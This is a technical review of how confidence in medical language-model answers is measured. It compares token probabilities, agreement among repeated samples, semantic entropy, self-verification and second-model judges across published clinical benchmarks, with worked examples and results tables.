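A diagnosis written out in full is harder to score than a one-letter answer. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that wrongly diagnosed "Anticholinergic Toxicity", a poisoning that certain drugs cause. The model wrote this as five tokens ("Ant", "ich", "olin", "ergic" and "toxicity"). It was very unsure about "Ant", but once it had written that token, it gave the later ones very high probabilities. The mean probability was 0.754, which looks like decent confidence in a wrong answer.

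An average token probability of 0.754 is low for a five-token term, because the average would be at least 0.80 if the last four tokens were certain, however improbable the first was. But the average can mislead when answers of different lengths are ranked together. For example, five tokens with probabilities of 0.10, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.87 average 0.754, so that diagnosis would rank above another patient's one-token diagnosis with a probability of 0.70, even though the model gave its first token a probability of only 0.10.

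| Score | Five-token diagnosis | One-token diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 0.754 | 0.70 |
| Minimum probability | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Perplexity | 1.70 | 1.43 |

Only the mean ranks the five-token diagnosis as the safer of the two. The other scores rank them correctly, so for an answer that is only a diagnosis, the problem is mostly the choice of formula.

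The other formulas also fail when the answer is a paragraph of explanation. A model may assign a high probability to a urinary infection but split the probability of its first word about equally between "This", "The" and "Based". The minimum probability then falls to about a third, although the choice of first word has no bearing on the diagnosis. The probability of the whole answer shrinks with every word. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a 20-token answer scores 0.36 and a 100-token answer scores 0.006. Perplexity corrects for length, but a single improbable word barely changes it. In that 100-token answer, lowering the probability of the drug's name, which matters to the doctor, from 0.95 to 0.10 raises the perplexity only from 1.05 to 1.08.

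The letter-only format avoids these problems only if the model answers immediately. If it reasons at length first, the final letter mostly repeats a conclusion it has already written, and the letter's probability may be close to 1 even if the reasoning could easily have led to a different answer. Bentegeac and colleagues expect reasoning models to make the problem harder because the decision no longer happens at a single token.

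Several methods try to pick out the tokens that matter. TokenSAR removes each token in turn, measures how much the meaning changes, and uses that change as a weight $r_l$ in the sum $-\sum_l r_l \log p_l$. In "Anticholinergic Toxicity" the weight would ideally fall on the part that identifies the poison, but it may not fall on the uncertain token "Ant". Claim conditioned probability uses the other tokens the model might have written. A second model judges whether each one would preserve the original meaning, contradict it, or do neither. The score is the probability of the tokens that preserve the meaning, divided by the total probability of those that preserve or contradict it.

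Neither score has solved the problem in medicine. When Ren and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 on three medical datasets, neither was the best token-level score on any of them. Mean entropy was the best on MedQA, with an AUROC of 0.766, but its AUROC on simulated consultations was only 0.501.

### The next word and the disease

A doctor may want the probability that a patient has a particular disease, which is different from confidence in an answer. Before a test result arrives, this is called the pre-test probability. A 20% chance of pneumonia calls for different action than a 90% chance.

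Token probabilities can be excellent for judging whether an answer is correct but useless for estimating how likely a diagnosis is. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of pneumonia, a 30% chance of a clot in the lung and a 30% chance of heart failure. If an exam question asks for the most likely diagnosis, a perfect model should give the letter for pneumonia a probability near 100%, because that answer is certainly correct. Reading that figure as the patient's chance of pneumonia would overstate it by about 60 percentage points.

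Asking a yes-or-no question about one disease removes this confusion. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tried this with the records of 660 patients at a large US medical center. Physicians had reviewed the charts and found sepsis in 43% of the patients, an arrhythmia in 16% and congestive heart failure in 11%. The researchers turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory values into a long sentence, gave it to two open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-chat, and asked whether the patient had a given disease, with "A. Yes" and "B. No" as the options. They applied softmax to the logits of the two answers and used the score for "Yes" as the model's estimate of the probability of disease.

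For comparison, they asked the models to state a percentage and trained XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, on the raw numbers. In a fourth approach, they trained XGBoost on the language models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text inside the model.

AUROC here is instead the chance that a patient with the disease gets a higher estimate than a patient without it. The token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.499 (95% confidence interval 0.478 to 0.519) and the stated percentages averaged 0.509, so both were about as good as guessing. The token estimates always fell between 0.323 and 0.337, which means the models gave every patient almost the same estimate.

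For comparison with the models' calibration errors, the third column below gives the ECE of a score that is 0.33 for every patient.

| Disease | Patients who had it | ECE if every estimate were 0.33 | Mistral, token probability | Llama, token probability | XGBoost on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 43% | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Arrhythmia | 16% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Heart failure | 11% | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

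The language models look better calibrated than the trained classifier on sepsis, but sepsis happened to be common enough in this group for a fixed guess of one in three to be close to the actual rate. The same guess was far off for the two rarer conditions. Stated percentages were also erratic. Adding the patient's sex to the description cut Llama's ECE for heart failure from 0.77 to 0.01.

XGBoost on the raw data did best on all three diseases, and XGBoost on the embeddings nearly matched it for sepsis. So the embeddings still held the information from the laboratory values, but the probability of "Yes" did not reflect it. The comparison favors the classifiers because they were trained on patients with known diagnoses, while the language models were given no examples. Gao and colleagues concede that this makes the strong embedding result unsurprising. Both language models are now old, and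 a newer one may interpret laboratory values far better.

Better methods of reading token probabilities would not by themselves fix the estimates. A model learns these probabilities by predicting text, and how often a disease's name follows a description in writing is not the same as how often patients who fit the description have the disease. Published case reports, for instance, overrepresent unusual diagnoses. A hospital would have to check the estimates against data from its own patients, as it would with any other risk score.

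### Which models still return token probabilities

All of these scores require access to token probabilities, which companies have been withdrawing. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini in 2024 because neither returned them, and few leading commercial models do so even now.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log probabilities only if they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Developers who want log probabilities therefore have to turn reasoning off, which probably leads to more mistakes on hard questions.

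Access to token probabilities can also be partial. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers testing GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 could get the probability of the token the model chose, but requests for two or more alternatives often returned a server error. The chosen token is enough to get the probability of the answer letter. Entropy over the options also requires the alternatives, but it did no better than the letter's probability on exam questions, so losing it matters little.

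*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log probabilities for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. A developer later reported, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that the Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro previews had stopped returning them. Another developer, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* whether this was a bug, and was told on Google's forum that it was intended for all 3.X models. Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them at that point.

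Anthropic lets users call Claude with software written for OpenAI's models, but according to its *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface ignores requests for log probabilities and always leaves the field for them empty.

Open-weight models have no such restriction, because anyone who runs one can read every probability it computes. Hosting companies also sell access to token probabilities. DeepInfra's *Log Probabilities* describes an option that returns up to 20 alternatives for each token, normally enough to cover all the answer letters of an exam question. A hospital with its own copy of a model can also keep that copy unchanged. With a hosted model, even a small update can shift the probabilities, and when the useful cut-off lies between 99% and 100%, a small shift may make that cut-off wrong.

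## Measuring agreement among repeated answers

A researcher who can't see token probabilities can still ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. This works with any model that produces text, and the model doesn't have to rate its own confidence. However, it takes more computation, because each question needs ten or more answers instead of one.

### From ten answers to a score

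The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Send the model the same question $K$ times, usually 10 to 15, at a temperature high enough for its answers to vary.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Calculate the share of answers in the largest group, or the entropy over all the groups.
4. Report an answer from the largest group together with that score.

If group $j$ contains $n_j$ of the $K$ answers, its share is $p_j = n_j/K$. Sample consistency is the largest of these shares. The entropy $H$ has the same formula as for answer letters, with shares in place of token probabilities. Dividing it by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. For a question with $k$ options:

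$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\log k}$$

Suppose a model answers a four-option question ten times and picks A seven times, B twice and C once. Sample consistency is 0.70. The entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.80 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The maximum for four options is 1.39, so the confidence score is 0.42. Other splits with the same largest group get different entropies:

| Ten answers split as | Sample consistency | Entropy, nats | Confidence from entropy |
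|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 3 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.32 |

Neither 0.70 nor 0.42 is the probability that A is right. Only a batch of questions with known answers can show which is closer.

Entropy figures from different papers are often on different scales. *HalluScan* (2026) divides entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, since ten open-ended answers can form up to ten groups. This would give the 7–2–1 split a confidence of 0.65 instead of 0.42. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, use base-10 logarithms and don't divide, so the same split would have an entropy of 0.35. With their 15 samples, the maximum is 1.18. They tried a cut-off of 0.3, about a quarter of the maximum, which accepts a question even when the answers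 split nine to six.

Temperature also matters. In *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy* (Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), raising GPT-4o's temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased the AUROC of entropy over counted groups from 0.67 to 0.75 and left accuracy almost unchanged. This fits Kang and colleagues' warning about low temperatures.

The number of samples limits how precise the score can be. If a model gives an answer 70% of the time in the long run, it will give that answer five to nine times in most batches of ten. A small difference in sample consistency between two questions could therefore easily be due to chance.

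### Deciding which answers agree

Grouping by meaning is the hard step, and studies do it in three different ways under similar names.

The simplest method is to count how often the model chooses each option. Two answers to a multiple-choice question agree when they give the same letter, so nobody has to interpret any text. This is exact, but it only works when someone has written the options in advance.

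For free text, most studies of semantic entropy use mutual entailment, which groups two answers together only if each entails the other. One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Penny-Dimri and colleagues give two differently worded sentences with the same meaning about preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. One describes it as high blood pressure and protein in the urine after 20 weeks, and the other says that these findings after 20 weeks indicate preeclampsia. "Bacterial pneumonia" entails "pneumonia" but not the reverse, so a strict test separates them even when a doctor would treat the patient the same way.

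A language model usually judges whether one answer entails another, and these checks can cost more than generating the answers. Fifteen answers form 210 ordered pairs. Wienholt and colleagues put the cost for GPT-4o at about $0.72 per question, including $0.61 for checking entailment. They had the same model answer the questions and group the answers, so a gap in its medical knowledge could affect both steps.

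Semantic entropy also has two versions. The original weights each answer by its token probabilities, while the discrete version counts answers, as in the example above. Penny-Dimri and colleagues found almost no difference between them at a temperature of 1.0, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.75, so users without access to token probabilities lose very little by using the discrete version.

The remaining approach compares embeddings. A separate, small model converts each answer to a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the score is the average similarity between the embeddings. This takes little compute, and because it doesn't sort answers into groups, it can count two answers as partly agreeing. But answers about the same patient share much of their vocabulary even when they disagree, which keeps the similarity high. For example, "hyperkalemia" (too much potassium) and "hypokalemia" (too little)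 may well get similar embeddings although they call for opposite treatments.

The choice of embedding model can also change the result. Ren and colleagues compared average similarity with GPT-4.1's accuracy as it received more information about simulated patients. The correlation was 0.785 with embeddings from BERT, a general language model, and 0.120 with a medical version of BERT. Each correlation was calculated from only six levels of information, so the difference may be partly due to chance, but medical training did not obviously help.

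Some papers mix these approaches. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) reports a "semantic entropy" computed by grouping answers whose embedding similarity exceeds 0.75. Two papers can therefore report different semantic entropy values for the same answers because they grouped the answers differently.

### Open-ended cases graded by physicians

Savage, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model uncertainty proxies*, compared three measures of uncertainty on questions without answer options: agreement among repeated answers, stated confidence and token probability. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2-70B and Llama 3-70B, all now old, on 418 MedQA questions from the later stages of the US medical licensing examination, 200 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and 105 patient scenarios written at Stanford. The journal cases were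 by far the hardest. GPT-4 got 32% of them right, compared with 69% of the MedQA questions and 62% of the Stanford scenarios.

Each model answered every question 15 times. For one agreement score, GPT-4 identified the most common answer and counted how many of the 15 matched it. For the other, the researchers averaged the embeddings of all 15 answers, took the answer closest to the average as the model's final one, and used the similarity among the embeddings as the score. Two physicians independently graded each final answer, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed 93% of the time, so grading errors probably had little effect on the results.

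Embedding agreement had the best discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79. GPT-4's grouping reached 0.66 to 0.74. Stated confidence and token probability were mostly below 0.70. On diagnosis, token probability reached that level only with GPT-3.5, and stated confidence only with GPT-4. Agreement did not always come first, however: stated confidence beat it for Llama 3 on diagnosis, and token probability beat it for Llama 2 on treatment. The best agreement score for each model was as follows:

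| Model | AUROC, diagnosis | AUROC, treatment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2-70B | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.68 | 0.75 |

The published range for embeddings, 0.68 to 0.79, matches the diagnosis column, so it seems to leave out treatment questions. On those questions, even the best agreement score for Llama 2 was close to guessing.

GPT-4's grouping was better calibrated than embedding similarity. Embedding similarities nearly all fell between 0.8 and 1.0, far above the models' accuracy, while the number of answers that GPT-4 grouped together followed accuracy fairly closely. Savage and colleagues recommend embeddings only to users who have enough reference cases to recalibrate the scores, and GPT-4's grouping to everyone else.

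Three of the four models had higher AUROCs on diagnosis than on treatment. Savage and colleagues suggest that many treatment questions have several acceptable answers and one best one, so a model may hesitate between good options or settle firmly on the second best. The mix of questions may also contribute, because only the diagnosis questions included a hard set, the journal cases. If the main results pool the three sources, as they seem to, a score can get a higher AUROC on diagnosis just by being lower on the journal cases than on the easier questions.

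Later results are less favorable to measuring agreement. Ren and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 on open-ended diagnosis, with varying amounts of patient information, and reported the best score of each type.

| Cases | Model | AUROC, best agreement score | AUROC, best stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA without options | Llama 3.1 | 0.685 | 0.641 |
| MedQA without options | GPT-4.1 | 0.667 | 0.642 |
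| DDXPlus, simulated patients | Llama 3.1 | 0.652 | 0.670 |
| DDXPlus, simulated patients | GPT-4.1 | 0.622 | 0.682 |
| MediTOD, doctor–patient dialogues | Llama 3.1 | 0.628 | 0.636 |
| MediTOD, doctor–patient dialogues | GPT-4.1 | 0.593 | 0.628 |

Agreement did better than self-rating only on MedQA, even though the comparison slightly favored agreement. Ren and colleagues chose the best of up to 13 agreement scores, but the best of at most four kinds of self-rating.

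### Semantic entropy on obstetrics questions

Penny-Dimri and colleagues tested semantic entropy on questions from the UK membership examinations in obstetrics and gynecology. The questions came from a private database, so they are unlikely to have been in GPT-4o's training data. The team converted them to short-answer format and removed those that needed images or tables, which left more than 1,600. GPT-4o answered each question ten times and grouped its answers by mutual entailment. It also graded the answer chosen for each question by checking whether that answer and the reference answer entailed each other.

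GPT-4o answered about half the questions correctly. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity, and did better on both recall and reasoning questions. Low perplexity can reflect confidence in the wording as well as in the facts, which may explain the difference.

Three specialists then reviewed 105 of the questions. With their grades, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose to 0.97, compared with 0.57 for perplexity. But the specialists found that the method had succeeded in grouping answers by meaning on only 30% of the questions.

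These two results can both hold because the definition of success was very strict. Every group had to have its own meaning, and every answer in a group had to share that meaning, so a single misplaced answer made the whole question a failure. Such an error may hardly change the entropy. Suppose ten answers have four meanings, in groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and GPT-4o wrongly splits the group of three into two and one. The entropy rises from 1.28 to 1.47 nats. Both values are far above zero, the entropy of a question with ten matching answers, so the order of these two questions stays the same, and AUROC depends only on how questions are ordered by entropy.

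The specialists' grades raise a different problem. Penny-Dimri and colleagues break them down by the number of groups that the ten answers formed:

| Number of groups | Largest group right, % | Answer with lowest perplexity right, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 57 |
| 2 | 11 | 37 |
| 3 | 0 | 50 |
| 4 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 | 5 | 11 |
| 6 | 0 | 50 |
| 7 | 0 | 50 |
| 8 | 0 | 33 |

The paper doesn't give the number of questions in each row, but the unrounded percentages limit the possible counts. Those in the first row, for example, fit 21 questions, 19 of which had a correct largest group. Ranking the questions by the number of groups alone then gives an AUROC of about 0.95 for the grades in the middle column, so the reported 0.97 is consistent with the table.

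The middle column is a strange measure of correctness, though. When all ten answers form one group, the answer with the lowest perplexity belongs to that group, so it should be right as often as the group is. But the specialists marked the group right 90% of the time and the single answer 57%. Either the groups contained answers with different meanings, or the specialists applied different standards to groups and single answers. The specialists may also have been unable to mark a group right when its answers conflicted. Disagreement would then make a "wrong" grade more likely regardless of what the answers were, which would raise the AUROC.

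Semantic entropy and perplexity also appear to have been scored against different grades, semantic entropy against the middle column and perplexity against the last. By the same rough reconstruction, the number of groups has an AUROC of only about 0.62 against the last column, not far above perplexity's 0.57. The 0.76 from the full set of questions is a safer estimate of how well semantic entropy works here, even though GPT-4o did the grading.

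### Newer models on ultrasound cases

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* repeated the comparison with more recent models. It used 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean teaching site, each with ultrasound images and sometimes other scans. Every model answered each case 20 times at a temperature of 1.0 and stated its confidence each time. Because each case had five options, the researchers could measure agreement by counting how often a model chose each letter.

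They also combined the two kinds of score. For each option, they multiplied its share of the answers by the average confidence the model stated when choosing it, and they kept the highest result. An option chosen 12 times out of 20 with an average confidence of 80% scores 0.6 × 80 = 48.

| Model | Majority answer right, % | AUROC, first stated confidence | AUROC, sample consistency | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, combined |
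|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.3 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 68.1 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.3 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 46.8 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Agreement was clearly better than stated confidence only for Gemini. For Claude, the first stated confidence had the highest AUROC. With 94 cases, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.1, so most differences within a row could be due to chance. The researchers devised the combined score after collecting the data, and they say it needs testing on other cases.

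The combined score had the best calibration for three of the models. For GPT-5, the ECE was 0.206 for sample consistency, 0.140 for entropy and 0.098 for the combined score. The study attributes the advantage of entropy to the extra information in how the minority answers spread, but the AUROCs show little sign of it. A simpler explanation is that the better-calibrated scores are lower, since any method that lowers an overconfident model's high scores will reduce the ECE. For example, if 19 of 20 answers agree and the average stated confidence is 85%, sample consistency is 0.95, the entropy score is 0.88 and the combined score is 0.81.

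All four models were overconfident by this measure. If sample consistency exceeded accuracy at every level, the ECEs imply that average consistency was between 86% and 89% for every model, while accuracy ranged from 47% to 72%. GPT-4o was about as consistent as GPT-5 but was wrong far more often, so average consistency would not help a hospital identify the more accurate model.

Claude's accuracy rose from 48.9% on its first answer to 55.3% on the majority of ten answers. The other models showed no clear gain.

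The researchers conclude that about ten repeats are enough. For Gemini, the correlation between agreement and accuracy rose from 0.35 with five repeats to about 0.51 with 15, but for GPT-4o no number of repeats helped. Ten repeats averaged 59 seconds per case with GPT-4o, about nine minutes with Gemini and nearly 16 minutes with GPT-5. A few stalled requests inflated the GPT-5 average. Sending the requests at the same time would shorten the wait but not reduce the cost.

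### When every answer is wrong in the same way

GPT-4o's results on the ultrasound cases probably reflect the main weakness of agreement scores, which is that a model can repeat the same error. Ren and colleagues give the example of a patient whose only reported symptom is a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia would all fit, so a model's answers ought to vary. But a model trained on far more text about flu may answer "flu" almost every time, and its sample consistency will be close to 1.

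The diagnosis of flu may well be right, but the score would still mislead a doctor who took it as a sign that the other diagnoses were unlikely. More generally, *Semantic Energy* (2025) explains that entropy measures how likely an answer is compared with the model's other answers. These relative likelihoods match the real world only if the training data reflected it and the model learned from the data without bias.

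Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats, using general-knowledge and school science questions. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer and 15 random samples all had the same wrong meaning. They tested semantic entropy separately on these errors and on errors that varied, each time against an equal number of right answers. On the science questions, semantic entropy's AUROC across four models was 0.82 to 0.88 when the errors varied and 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent.

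That drop follows almost directly from the definition. A self-consistent error has a semantic entropy of about zero, and no right answer can score lower. Some right answers vary a little, so they score as less certain than the errors, which pushes the AUROC below 0.5.

Larger models don't seem to solve this. Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining mistakes may be ones that agreement scores cannot detect. The exact count depends on settings such as temperature. Tan and colleagues sampled at 0.5, and a higher temperature would have made some of the repeated answers vary.

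Estimates of how often models repeat an error across samples vary widely. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama 3-8B gave identical outputs in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on a reading-comprehension test. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that more than 68% of one class of errors persisted across ten samples. The second figure is higher at least partly because it covers only errors that instruction-tuned models made with high confidence.

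*The Alignment Paradox* also tested whether any score could find wrong answers among those with a token probability of at least 0.95. Sample consistency had an AUROC of 0.535 for one model and 0.516 for another. The entropy of the next-token distribution did better, at 0.686 and 0.732. Even when one token has nearly all the probability, the spread of the rest gives some information about which answers are wrong, but 10 or 15 samples are too few to reveal it.

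Wienholt and colleagues found repeated errors in radiology. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered 706 questions about medical images, and the researchers discarded every question with a base-10 entropy above 0.3. GPT-4o's accuracy on the remaining 334 questions was 76.3%, up from 51.7% on the full set. GPT-4.1 varied its answers less, so it kept 499 questions, and its accuracy rose only from 54.8% to 68.3%. (The abstract gives 63.8%, but the paper's results for its two datasets add up to 68.3%.)

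The filter did not improve accuracy on questions that asked what was abnormal in an image. GPT-4.1 got 12.8% of these 125 questions right. Its answers agreed often enough to pass the filter on 31 of them, and it got three of those right, or 9.7%.

Researchers can also provoke repeated errors deliberately. For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar pattern points to the wrong answer. In one, a patient on a blood thinner has symptoms that suggest bleeding in the brain, but the patient has no brain. On another, about an amputated limb, OpenAI's o1 proposed measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

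Five physicians averaged 66% on these questions. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 52%, and o1 got 48%. Kim and colleagues ran each model 15 times and measured confidence by how much its answers agreed, citing Savage and colleagues' results. The top models were overconfident by both sample consistency and entropy, and smaller models were worse.

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy varied little between runs on most of the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed. It was right in at least 11 of the 15 runs on nine questions and in at most four runs on eight. The other three questions fell in between.

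These questions are a worst case, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that doctors are unlikely to meet them in practice. None of the models is newer than early 2025, and later ones may get fewer of these questions wrong. The test settings also made repeated answers more likely to agree. The researchers set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it, and varied the prompt only by changing the patient's age by up to ten days. Some of the measured overconfidence probably comes from these settings, although the models in the ultrasound study were also overconfident at a temperature of 1.0.

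## Checking an answer with further questions or a second model

Verification methods can catch errors that a model repeats in every sample. They involve questioning the model about the facts behind its answer, having a second model judge the answer, or comparing the answer with medical texts.

### Questioning the explanation

Wu, Yu and Zhou (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation of Large Language Models in Medical Question Answering*, proposed a method called Two-phase Verification, which needs only the text a model produces:

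1. The model answers the question and explains its answer step by step.
2. It writes one verification question for each statement in the explanation.
3. It answers each verification question without seeing the explanation.
4. It answers each one again, this time with the original statement in the prompt.
5. A small language model, DeBERTa, checks whether the two answers entail each other.
6. The share of statements whose two answers don't match is the uncertainty score.

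In the paper's example, an explanation describes ringed sideroblasts (immature red blood cells with a ring of iron around the nucleus) as a characteristic feature of iron overload. The model turns this statement into the question "What condition are ringed sideroblasts typically indicative of?" If it gives the textbook answer, "sideroblastic anemia", without the statement in the prompt but "iron overload" with it, the statement counts as inconsistent because neither answer entails the other. If the explanation's three other statements are all consistent, the uncertainty score is 0.25.

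The method adapts Chain-of-Verification, an earlier technique for getting a model to correct its own mistakes. In Chain-of-Verification, the model also answers verification questions without seeing the explanation, but it then judges whether each answer is consistent with the original statement. Wu and colleagues argue that the model may mistake different wording for a different meaning, and that the independent answer may contain more or less detail than the statement. Their method instead compares two answers to the same question, which is easier.

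The resulting score is crude because an error that invalidates the answer counts no more than an error on a side issue. Checking an explanation with five statements also requires ten verification answers, as many as a typical sampling method uses.

### The 2024 benchmark

Wu and colleagues compared seven methods on PubMedQA, MedQA and MedMCQA, using the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the three question sets.

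| Method | 7b | 13b | Both sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical similarity (shared wording among repeated answers) | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Predictive entropy (from token probabilities) | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Step verification (the model labels each statement true or false) | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
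| Two-phase Verification | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Two-phase Verification had the highest overall average and came first in three of the six combinations of model and question set. But length-normalized entropy and Chain-of-Verification did slightly better on average with the 7b model. Chain-of-Verification on PubMedQA gave the highest single result, 0.69.

The paper concludes that larger models tend to give better uncertainty estimates, but its table doesn't support this. From the 7b to the 13b model, the average AUROC fell for all three entropy methods and for Chain-of-Verification. It rose for the other three methods, though one of them, lexical similarity, only went from worse than guessing to slightly better than guessing. Averaged over all seven methods, the AUROC was 0.542 for the smaller model and 0.539 for the larger one. Two sizes of one model are also too few to establish a trend.

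These figures are now mostly of historical interest, partly because the models were so poor at medical questions. The 7b model got 30% of the MedQA questions right, when random guessing among four options would get 25%. If it could answer some questions and guessed at random on the rest, nearly four-fifths of its right answers were lucky guesses. AUROC counts those guesses as right answers, so even a confidence score that perfectly separated guesses from the other answers would have reached only about 0.61. Low AUROCs on MedQA are therefore weak evidence against the methods.

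The settings also disadvantaged the sampling methods. Wu and colleagues drew five answers per question at a temperature of 0.5, while later studies usually drew at least ten, often at 1.0.

### Whether the second look is independent

Chain-of-Verification and Two-phase Verification both rely on the assumption that a model is less likely to repeat a false statement when the statement isn't in its prompt. But if a model has learned that ringed sideroblasts indicate iron overload, it will answer "iron overload" both times, and the check will miss the error. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the model's own knowledge limits Two-phase Verification. They tried to supplement that knowledge with text from Wikipedia, but the search results were often irrelevant to the verification questions.

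In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models on five sets of questions about medical images. When a model answered a question wrongly and was asked it again without seeing its first answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time. This test repeated the whole question, and the narrower questions used in Chain-of-Verification may work better. Results may also differ for larger models and text-only questions.

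When asked to judge their own answers, the same models accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. Each model was also more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those from the other five, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were.

Jin and colleagues got better results by making the check more specific. Their method, MirageCheck, has the model produce a rival answer and identify a visual detail that would distinguish it from the original. The model then describes that detail without seeing either answer, and the description is used to choose between the two. An early version rejected 23.9% of the wrong answers the models had accepted, but also 12.1% of the right ones. The final version's rate of accepting wrong answers was 14.6 percentage points lower than that of the best method that only hid the original answer.

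### A second model as judge

If models tend to accept their own errors, it makes sense to check the answer with a different model. A second model can catch a mistake that the first one repeats in every sample, unless it shares the misconception, and models trained on similar text probably share quite a few.

Most tests of judges use planted errors, so the researchers know which answers are false. For *MedHallu*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 questions from PubMedQA and had Qwen2.5-14B write a false answer to each, about as long as the true one. Three other models then had to pick the more accurate of the two answers. The researchers normally kept a false answer only if it fooled at least one of the three models, and classed it as hard if it fooled all of them.

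The benchmark reports F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged answers that are false, with recall, the share of false answers that the detector flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If half the answers are false, a detector that flags every answer has an F1 of 0.67. Five of the 14 models tested show the range of results:

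| Detector | All answers, no reference text | All answers, with reference text | Hard answers, no reference text | Hard answers, with reference text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 0.877 | 0.625 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.619 | 0.852 | 0.483 | 0.769 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.607 | 0.841 | 0.446 | 0.761 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B (medical) | 0.484 | 0.424 | 0.483 | 0.423 |
| Llama3-Med42-8B (medical) | 0.416 | 0.797 | 0.264 | 0.707 |

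Without reference text, GPT-4o was the only model to beat 0.67. Pandit and colleagues say that size doesn't guarantee better detection, since the small Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.606 and beat several larger models. But Qwen2.5-3B scored well because it flagged so many answers, and its precision was only 0.495, no better than chance.

Providing the reference text, which was the abstract each question came from, raised GPT-4o's F1 by 0.14 and most other models' by more. OpenBioLLM got worse, although the paper says that every model improved. Letting GPT-4o answer "not sure" raised its F1 from 0.737 to 0.795, but it then gave a verdict on only 34% of the answers, so a doctor would have to check the rest.

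The planted errors are not much like the ones a doctor needs help with. About 76% of them misread the question. In the paper's example, a question about vitamin C and sepsis survival is answered with general facts about vitamin C, and a doctor would notice the mismatch without a detector. Only 0.5% of the false answers contain invented methods or data.

Wording also helps identify some of the false answers. In MedHallu, people wrote the true answers and a model wrote the false ones. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found that a simple comparison of wording had an AUROC of 0.71 on MedHallu, without using any information about a model's knowledge. The judge in *CareGuardAI* (2026) reached 0.77 on 200 samples from the same benchmark, so writing style may account for part of its success. The judge was weaker on subtle, plausible errors.

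Judges did much worse on replies from mental-health chatbots. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), GPT models caught only 9.3% of the hallucinations. SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated samples, also did poorly, with an F1 below 0.30.

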